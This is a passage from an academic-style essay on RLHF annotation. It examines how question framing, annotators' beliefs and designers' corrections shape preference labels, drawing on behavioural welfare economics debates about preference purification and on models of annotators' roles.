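But "Which path has the highest score so far?" is an arithmetic question. Someone can answer it correctly while thinking the other path is better, and apparently many participants did. Participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The partial-return group averaged 4.2 and the regret group 6.3. The partial-return group's labels are therefore poor evidence of which path people preferred, although they are good evidence of the points along each path.

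Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also give a reason for intervening that would apply even if designers had a perfect model of how people choose. A designer might still want people to follow a different model, they write, because it makes the algorithm more tractable or reduces the data it needs.

Nobody has taught annotators a point system for the warm and blunt replies. An annotator may pick the warm reply when asked which has better immediate outcomes, because the user will calm down, and the blunt one when asked which reflects better judgement, because the user will rehearse more. She can answer both questions honestly without changing her values. Each question measures a narrower judgement more clearly than "Which do you prefer?" does, but neither shows how she would weigh the two judgements against each other.

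For that reason, their suggestion of collecting several datasets under different questions is more promising than getting all annotators to follow one model. In their lottery example, partial return shows that winning is better than losing, while regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake, and an agent needs both pieces of information.

The experiments involved decisions that unfold over several steps. Most reward modelling for language models treats a whole reply as one step, where the differences between these models of preference largely disappear. The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence that how annotators are questioned and trained can change their labels than that these particular models would help a chatbot. They may become more relevant as developers train agents on longer tasks.

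### What annotators believe about the system

Regret compares a path with what a perfect player would do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) questions whether annotators should imagine a perfect player. In its example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for an excellent driver but worse for a clumsy one. An annotator who overestimates the car's driving ability will pick the cliff road, and training on that label could cause the car to drive off the cliff.

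The belief-based model keeps the logistic form of the regret model, but scores each action by what the annotator expects the agent to do afterwards. Suppose a safe action is worth 0, and a risky action leads to a position where the agent wins 10 points if it chooses correctly and loses 10 if it chooses wrongly. If the agent chooses wrongly with probability p, the risky action is worth 10 − 20p on average, so an annotator should pick it only if p is below one half. Two annotators who value points identically will disagree if one expects p to be 0.2 and the other 0.6.

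According to Dandekar and colleagues, the ideal beliefs are those that produce the labels from which the trained agent will do best. With unlimited, noiseless labels and an agent that can learn any behaviour, this means assuming perfect play. Otherwise annotators should judge by the best the agent can realistically achieve after training. Under simplified conditions, the researchers prove that

performance with mistaken beliefs ≥ best achievable performance − δ / (1 − γ),

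where δ is the largest error in an annotator's estimate of an action's value and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At a γ of 0.9, an error of one point can cost at most 10 points, and at 0.99 at most 100. This is a worst case, not a prediction.

They then simulated annotators in a small grid with a goal and two cliffs. The agent moved at random some fraction of the time, and the simulated annotators made an assumption about that fraction that could be wrong. The table gives the average score after training.

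| Annotator assumes | Agent 0% random | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% random | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% random | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% random | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% random | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Correct beliefs gave the best score in three of the four columns, as the theory suggests. But assuming a perfect agent was best in two columns and only 0.37 and 1.09 points below the best score in the others. Underestimating a perfect agent lowered the score by more than four points. In this grid, at least, the standard assumption of a perfect agent was a good default.

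To test whether beliefs affect real people's labels, Dandekar and colleagues showed participants a video of a simulated self-driving car. One group saw it drive safely, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. The researchers told participants that their answers would help improve the car. Attention checks and balancing reduced the original 259 participants to 46 per group.

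People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be the more cautious of the two about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, so the videos could have affected which answers were included.

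Participants who saw the crash also wrote more negative comments about the car's abilities, which supports the researchers' explanation. But a crash video may make people more worried about crashes, whatever they think of this car. A video of a different car crashing would have helped separate the two explanations.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about the system's known limitations, and suggest collecting labels in rounds, with examples of the latest version's behaviour before each round. Both require the designer to predict what training will achieve, and annotators may not understand a technical description of the limits. The grid results suggest that a designer who is too pessimistic could do more harm than one who lets annotators assume the system is competent.

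Annotators may also answer differently when they know what their labels are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed they were training an AI system adjusted their answers, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. An annotator who likes the warm reply might still reject it because she doesn't want chatbots to comfort people. A designer would need to ask her different questions to learn what users will enjoy and to get advice on how chatbots should behave.

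### Annotation as a survey

Collecting labels looks a lot like running a survey, because the question, the instructions and the annotator's beliefs all affect the label. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) argues that RLHF combines survey research with content moderation. It resembles a survey because it collects and aggregates people's judgements, and it resembles content moderation because it determines what a model may produce.

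They focus on how companies select and instruct annotators. They find current practice weak by the standards of survey research in four areas: whether the questions measure what they claim to, whom the annotators are supposed to represent, how developers combine the answers, and how developers interpret them. Drawing on content moderation, they also argue that rules about acceptable output are buried so deeply in the process that outsiders can hardly examine them.

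D'Alonzo and colleagues base this on a critical reading of OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documents since 2017. Such documents can show that disclosure is inadequate, but not how carefully a company tests its questions in private. D'Alonzo and colleagues therefore mainly recommend much stronger transparency and outside scrutiny.

Eckman (2025), a survey methodologist, recommends recruiting a large and diverse group of annotators, paying them adequately, writing instructions at an eighth-grade reading level, testing the instructions and the screen before use, and documenting everything. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) taught similar lessons to survey researchers in a short course, *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*. Guidelines with many pages of corner cases may be hard to keep simple, but a pilot with a few dozen annotators would at least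 show which rules they misread.

Eckman also describes weighting labels to match a population, as pollsters do. If people over 60 supply 5% of the labels but make up 20% of users, each of their labels gets a weight of 4 and every other label gets 0.84. This corrects for who answered, provided that the older annotators resemble the older users. It doesn't correct for a leading question, because the weights apply to the distorted answers too.

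Documentation takes the least work of the changes listed here and would make the others easier to check. If a company published its exact questions, screen layouts and instructions with a sample of pairs, outside researchers could show the same pairs to new annotators, reword the questions and measure how many labels changed.

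## Whether correction imposes the designer's values

A designer who discounts a label or rewords a question has to decide which influences on an annotator's choice should count. A critic could therefore argue that correction replaces the annotators' values with the designer's:

1. To correct labels, a designer needs a standard for which choices are mistaken.
2. Choices alone don't supply one.
3. So the designer supplies it.
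4. So the corrected reward model carries the designer's values instead of the annotators'.

The first step is true, but some standards require much stronger assumptions than others. The designer only has to believe that screen position is irrelevant to shuffle the replies, but she has to believe that annotators were wrong to like flattery to discount the labels that favour it.

The second step follows from Armstrong and Mindermann's result that any set of values fits any behaviour, given a suitable account of how the person plans. Asking annotators what they meant doesn't solve this, because what people say is also behaviour. The designer would have to assume that they are sincere and know their own minds, though most of us make that assumption about each other every day.

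The third step is true only in the weak sense that the designer always chooses which standard to apply. She may take that standard from probability theory, the law or the annotators themselves rather than invent it.

The fourth step doesn't follow. A copy-editor who changes "teh" to "the" applies a standard that the writer shares, but one who changes "protesters" to "rioters" may be putting her own opinion under the writer's name. Both editors need a standard from outside the text, but only the second might be imposing her own values. For each correction, a designer likewise has to find out whether the annotators share the standard behind it.

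The standard also matters more for close pairs than for lopsided ones. Suppose the designer thinks a frame favours reply A and subtracts its effect. If 55% of labels favour A, the score gap is 0.20 points, and any assumed effect larger than that gives B the higher score. If 95% of labels favour A, the gap is 2.9 points, and to reverse it she would have to claim that the frame alone could turn an even split into a 95% majority.

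### Purified preferences

Economists have had much the same dispute about welfare. They traditionally judged policies by how well they satisfied people's preferences, which they inferred from choices. When psychologists showed that choices vary with framing, many economists began to treat inconsistent choices as mistakes. They tried to work out what each person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. Hausman calls this preference purification. Horter and colleagues treat labels similarly, assuming that annotators have true preferences that cognitive bias can obscure.

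Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that economists who correct people's choices to recover their preferences are modelling a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, which the shell distorts before the person acts on them. No economist believes this literally, but the method makes sense only if people have a hidden capacity for consistent judgement.

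One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were given the mug and then named a selling price valued it at $7.12. Both groups faced the same outcomes, so it's hard to see what could justify the difference. But the experiment doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

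Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. When energy companies sell identical electricity under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to pick the cheapest. An economist can safely call this a mistake because the tariffs can be ranked by price whatever the customer thinks, while there is no such independent ranking for mugs.

They also question whether better reasoning would make people consistent. Suppose Joe is more likely to buy cream cake when a cafeteria displays it prominently. If he had Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information, he might stop being influenced by the display. But none of these guarantees that he would, since a prominent cake may simply be more tempting.

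The same doubt applies to the annotator who picks the warm reply whenever its kindness comes to mind first. With perfect attention she would always consider both its kindness and its lack of urgency, but the layout could still affect how she weighs them. If it did, there may be no fact about what she would choose "without the bias".

A purification method produces an answer whether or not the person ever had a consistent preference. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal for doctors who have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor fits a model that includes the patient's aversion to losses and distorted sense of probability. She then replaces those two parts with the values for a perfectly rational person and uses the resulting model to choose the treatment. A designer who estimates a frame effect and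 sets it to zero is doing the same thing.

Hausman replied that purification doesn't need an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can say that he prefers fruit without supposing that an inner agent has weighed the options. Hausman also suggested finding out people's preferences experimentally, by presenting the options without bias.

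The critics' response, *‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), adds detail to Joe's story. Joe also values small pleasures and thinks there is a place in life for spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but he would have regretted the fruit in the cafeteria if he had brought too little money for cake. If we asked Joe which of these moments represents his true self, his answer might depend on where we asked him.

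Critics of correction doubt that an unbiased presentation exists. Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers favoured one bet when choosing between two and the other when pricing them, and neither method is obviously biased. Calling one of the answers an error does not help explain why they differ.

An annotator could easily be in Joe's position. In a training session on concise advice, she might say she should have picked the blunt reply to the panicking presenter, but in a session on distressed users, she might defend the warm reply. If the designer assumes she was thinking clearly in the first session and not the second, the designer is deciding which considerations should matter more.

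Infante and colleagues conclude that there is no general reason to expect context-free preferences to exist, which is weaker than saying that they never do. An annotator who meant to click A but hit B had an intended choice, and correcting her label restores it. The critique applies mainly to annotators who understood both replies and still chose differently in different frames.

### The nearest consistent version

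Another defence of purification avoids assuming an inner agent by changing what "rational" means. On the philosopher John Broome's account, rationality depends on how a person's attitudes fit together, however she came to have them. Her attitudes are inconsistent if, for example, she intends to stay healthy and believes that this requires choosing fruit, yet intends to choose cake. We could define her purified preferences as those she would have if her attitudes were consistent but otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones.

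However, there may be several nearest versions. Joe could become consistent by giving up the cake, or by giving up his intention to stay healthy. The annotator who picked A over B, B over C and C over A has a similar problem. Reversing any one of her three labels removes the loop:

| Label reversed | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C |
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |

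Each repair takes one change and puts a different reply first. A defender of this approach can break the tie with outside evidence, such as the general fact that health is good for people. A designer could similarly argue that nervous presenters need sound advice more than kindness, which would favour C. She may well be right, but that judgement about presenters didn't come from her annotator's labels. This annotator had also followed the designer's guidelines exactly, so there was no error for the repair to correct.

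Philosophers still disagree about how serious the inner-agent objection is. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) responds to it on behalf of theories that define welfare by informed preferences. Designers therefore can't assume that purification is sound or that it has been discredited.

### Deferring to people's own ends

In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2020) asks how an economist can measure people's welfare while deferring to their own views about their interests. Thoma thinks most forms of purification fail to do this, whichever way they define latent preferences. If latent preferences are real mental states, everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against her own better judgement, which is hard to believe. If they are only the preferences a person would have under ideal conditions,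 they may have little to do with what she wants now. For example, someone who already knew everything might have no wish to read, but an ignorant person might still want to learn.

Thoma proposes deferring to people's direct desires, meaning their attitudes to particular features of the options. An annotator may care about kindness, brevity and truth before she sees two replies. She forms a preference between the replies by weighing those features, and she can weigh them badly by her own standards.

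Thoma identifies mistakes using a test that Bernheim proposed in 2016. Under this test, a choice is a mistake if the person relied on a description of the options that conflicts with information available to her, and would have chosen differently without that error.

An annotator may want truthful answers but pick a false one about tax law. If a tax guide on her screen contradicted the answer and she misread it, she made a mistake by this test, and correcting her label serves her own goal. If she had no information against the answer, she made no mistake by this test. The designer should still replace the label because users need correct tax advice, but should justify the change by that need, without claiming to have recovered what the annotator really preferred.

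An annotator who understands both the warm and the blunt reply, but picks one on a phone and the other on a computer, also passes the test both times. Thoma would infer that the annotator's desires are too imprecise to rank the two. This supports Bernheim and Rangel's rule of leaving such pairs unranked, without assuming an inner agent. A perfectly rational annotator might still settle on one ranking to stop others exploiting her inconsistency, but that ranking would be arbitrary and wouldn't show what the actual annotator's desires favour.

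Thoma admits that this approach still allows mild paternalism, since the economist may overrule people about how to achieve their ends. If we defer to people who are wrong about what is good for them, it's unclear why we shouldn't also defer when they are wrong about the means.

The worry about paternalism has less force for annotators, because correcting a label doesn't interfere with the annotator's life. Overcorrecting it is more like misquoting her, because the dataset then attributes to her a judgement she never made. Paternalism is a bigger concern for users, who may get a chatbot that reflects what the designer thinks they ought to want.

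### Four corrections compared

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule explicit human feedback risks paternalism, but they give two reasons for doing it. First, they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. Second, biases that help people make quick decisions could do harm in a language model, because users may accept its answers with little questioning.

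The second reason is persuasive when a right answer exists. In the medical example, a doctor sees asthma on a patient's chart and then misses signs of heart failure, an error nobody would want a model to copy. But this reason again concerns what users need, so it can't show that the correction recovers annotators' preferences.

The first reason depends on what the experiments established. Some had a right answer to compare people's choices with, while others showed only that people were inconsistent. Four possible corrections illustrate the difference:

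| Correction | What determines the right answer | What the designer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Balance the screen order | Neither order has priority | Position is irrelevant |
| Discount a probability fallacy | Probability theory | Annotators were judging probability |
| Give equivalent prompts the same harm score | Consistency requires equal scores, but not a particular score | The prompts are equivalent, and one score is right |
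| Discount "biased" political labels | People disagree | Which side's reasons count as bias |

Correcting for screen order comes closest to a copy-editor fixing a typo, because the designer can show each reply first equally often without judging which is better.

The designer can show annotators why the popular answer to the Linda problem violates the rules of probability, and many would presumably accept the correction. But she has to assume that they were answering the question she had in mind. Someone who read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist" made no error of probability, although that annotator's label is still misleading as training data.

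**Equivalent harm prompts.** Annotators in PluriHarms gave average harm scores of 79.6 and 64.7 to two requests about sabotaging a reactor. If the requests are equally harmful, their scores should match, but as with the mugs, the inconsistency doesn't show what the right score is. Suppose a company refuses requests that score above 75. It would refuse both if it used the higher score for both, and neither if it used the lower score or the average of 72. The designer may have excellent reasons to choose the higher score, since sabotaging a reactor is extremely dangerous. But those reasons come from her view of the danger, which most annotators probably share, and not from the discovery that wording affects scores.

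Suppose annotators compare two answers about changing a country's voting system, one cautious and one in favour of reform. Psychologists have found that people often favour the status quo and are often too optimistic. A judge model could therefore attribute a label for caution to status quo bias, or a label for reform to excessive optimism. If annotators are evenly split and the judge removes half of the labels for caution, reform gets two-thirds of the remaining labels and a reward 0.69 points higher. This shift happens without any annotator changing her mind or any experiment showing that the cautious ones were wrong.

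Horter and colleagues' restriction to documented biases would not rule out the political correction, because status quo bias is well documented. They would need a narrower rule that allows a correction only with independent evidence that the particular answer is wrong. Their own experiment mostly stays within such a rule, since each question came with a designated better answer. They also left stereotyping out of their larger dataset because they considered it a social rather than a cognitive bias. This was reasonable for their purposes, but it shows that even a list of recognised biases reflects decisions about what to include.

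### Three roles for annotators

Whether overruling annotators is wrong also depends on what the designer asked them to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

- Annotators may extend the designer's judgement, by deciding cases as she would if she had time.
- They may provide evidence, either about facts (such as whether a claim is true) or about what a community thinks (such as whether people find a phrase offensive).
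- They may hold authority, which means that their decision gives the designer a reason to act even if she disagrees with it and has learned nothing new from it.

Ouyang and colleagues openly chose the first role for InstructGPT. In a passage that Coyne quotes, they wrote, "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They explained that they wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions about edge cases. They also used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cutoff when selecting annotators.

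The imposition argument is right that correcting labels in a dataset like this imposes the researchers' values, but that is not an objection here, because the researchers wanted the reward model to reflect their values and hired annotators to help. If an annotator misjudged what they wanted, correcting her label would be ordinary quality control. The objection would apply only if the researchers then presented the result as what people in general prefer.

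Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, said that in collecting their early helpfulness and harmlessness data they mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and didn't filter annotators by agreement. Coyne classes these labels as evidence. A designer who later adjusts them to match her own idea of harmlessness removes the independence that made them useful as evidence.

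Suppose researchers screen annotators with 20 pairs, of which 12 have a factual answer and 8 are politically contested. One group of annotators shares the researchers' politics and another doesn't. Every annotator gets 11 of the 12 factual pairs right. On the contested pairs, annotators in the first group agree with the researchers on 7 of the 8, and those in the second group on 2. Annotators in the first group therefore score 90% and those in the second 65%, so a 75% cutoff would keep everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

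If the annotators' job is to extend the researchers' judgement, this is a sensible way to find people who can do it. If their job is to provide evidence about facts, it needlessly excludes people who are just as accurate. If they are meant to show what the public thinks, it could remove a view held by 60% of the public from the data.

Coyne's distinction gives different verdicts on different corrections:

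| Correction | Extending the designer's judgement | Evidence about facts | Evidence about community views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the screen order | Proper | Proper | Proper | Proper |
| Discount a probability fallacy | Proper | Proper | Overreach if the community reasons the same way | Proper only under rules fixed beforehand |
| Remove annotators who disagree with the designer | Proper | Proper only if the designer knows better | Overreach | Overreach |

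Whether the designer may remove inconsistent annotators, as Ghafouri and colleagues did, also depends on the annotators' role. Removing them makes sense if she wants reliable evidence about harm. But if annotators hold authority, she can't remove them for inconsistency, any more than an election official can remove voters who have changed their minds.

Coyne recommends separate annotation processes for different kinds of question. Annotators would usually extend the company's judgement on style, since a company has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks. They would provide evidence on factual accuracy and offensiveness, and hold authority on political controversies. One such controversy is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The election result is a fact, but Coyne thinks the decision to refuse raises questions of democratic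 legitimacy.

The case of the panicking presenter is harder to classify. Choosing between warmth and bluntness looks like a matter of style, which would let the designer overrule annotators freely. But tone may also affect whether the user rehearses and how much he relies on the chatbot next time, and annotators could provide useful evidence on these factual questions. The designer has to decide how to separate the stylistic question from the factual ones, and that decision can determine whether she is entitled to overrule the annotators.

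Coyne thinks annotators can have authority only as a random or representative group, and probably only if the company has agreed to be bound by their decisions. Contractors' usual pools of annotators don't meet these conditions, so few existing labels have authority that a designer would violate by correcting them. A more common risk is that the designer will describe the process misleadingly. Coyne warns that a company could claim to follow independent annotators while keeping control, which would make it look less responsible for any harm the model did.

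Many annotators may not know which role they have. InstructGPT's annotators had instructions to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that these instructions didn't specify whether to apply company policy, their own view or community standards. If annotators interpreted the instructions differently, the dataset mixes labels that the designer may freely overrule with labels that she shouldn't, with no record of which are which.

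### Leaving the labels alone

A defender of correction can reply that uncorrected labels aren't neutral either. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar argument about cafeterias. If customers take whatever is most prominent, the cafeteria's director influences what they eat however she arranges the food. She can't give them what they would have chosen on their own, because what they choose always depends on some arrangement. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she should arrange the food to make customers better off.

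The first part of this argument fits annotation well. The mix of annotators using phones and computers can decide which reply scores higher, and a designer who doesn't correct the labels accepts whatever mix the contractor recruited. Once she knows this, she can't disclaim responsibility for the result by saying she only recorded what people chose.

But it doesn't follow that the designer knows what annotators truly prefer. Infante and colleagues notice that Thaler and Sunstein use the instability of people's choices to show that a cafeteria director has to intervene, but also want her to follow the customers' own judgement of what makes them better off. If that judgement changes with the arrangement too, she can't use it to decide how to arrange the food.

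The designer can also balance the frames if they are symmetric, as with screen order, or match the conditions in which people will read the replies. If 70% of users are on phones, she could weight the labels so that phones supply 70% of them. This weighting also reflects a value judgement, that a reply should suit the setting in which people read it. Most annotators could probably accept that judgement even if they disagree about whether warmth is better than bluntness.

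Raw labels do have the advantage that other people can still correct them differently. If a designer overwrites the labels or deletes the ones she discounts, nobody can later undo her decision. She should therefore store her corrections separately from the original choices, whichever she trains on.

### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to ask annotators whether they endorse a correction. The designer shows an annotator her original choice, the proposed change and the reason for it. If most annotators accept the reason, that is some evidence that they share the designer's standard.

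This evidence has weaknesses. Annotators work for the designer and may agree just to please her. Wu's participants often defended choices they had never made. Joe's answer might also depend on whether we asked him by the mirror or in the cafeteria. *Which choices merit deference?* illustrates the problem with Norah, who chooses an apple a week in advance and a Snickers bar on the day. The paper compares three behavioural proxies for what is good for her by her own judgement. If we asked for Norah's endorsement, she would be judging again, and we would still need a reason to trust that judgement more than either of her choices.

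A designer can make corrections less likely to pass the test by accident. She can ask about the general rule before annotators see which reply it favours, and ask again on another day. She can also mix in sham corrections, which are random changes with plausible reasons attached, and tell annotators beforehand that some corrections will be shams. If annotators accept 90% of the real corrections and 85% of the sham ones, their endorsement means very little, but it means much more if they accept only 20% of the sham ones.

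Another safeguard is to publish the standard. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, argue that economists have no agreed way to make such inferences, and so must be explicit about the values they rely on. The designer of a reward model would likewise publish which influences they treated as irrelevant, what instructions they gave any judge model, and how many labels changed in each direction. If 90% of the discounted labels on political questions came from one side, outsiders could see that and ask why.

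Lecouteux and Mitrouchev also warn that defining welfare in advance can violate normative individualism, the principle that judgements about people's welfare should rest on their own values. This suggests that if annotators pick A over B in every frame, the designer can't claim that a correction ranking B first represents their preferences. She may still have good reasons for the correction, as with the false tax answer, but she should list it separately as an override.

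Publishing a standard doesn't mean others share it, and readers may not be able to tell how much the results depend on it. A designer can show them by reporting results under several standards. For the pair that annotators judge differently in frames f and g, readers could then see that the winner depends on which frame she assumes is neutral. For large datasets, she could report the smallest frame effect that would reverse each ranking, and the share of pairs that an effect of half a point would reverse. However, she still has to choose which standards to include and what to train the language model on.

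The designer could also leave unstable pairs unranked, as Thoma's argument recommends. This avoids inventing a preference, but it takes more than dropping a pair from the training data. The reward model will still score both replies based on what it learned from other pairs, and it may well rank the warm reply higher because annotators liked warmth elsewhere. Training the model to give both replies equal scores doesn't help either, because that treats them as tied rather than unranked.

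One way to keep a pair unranked is to train a separate reward model under each standard, and count one reply as better only when all the models score it higher. In the example with frames f and g, a model that treats f as neutral would score A higher and one that treats g as neutral would score B higher, so the language model would get no reward for moving from one reply to the other. Training takes several times as much computation, and if the standards differ widely, the models may rank few pairs the same way. The language model must also still answer the panicking presenter. Without a reward either way, it will tend to keep the tone it learned in its first round of training, from example answers that the designer also selected.
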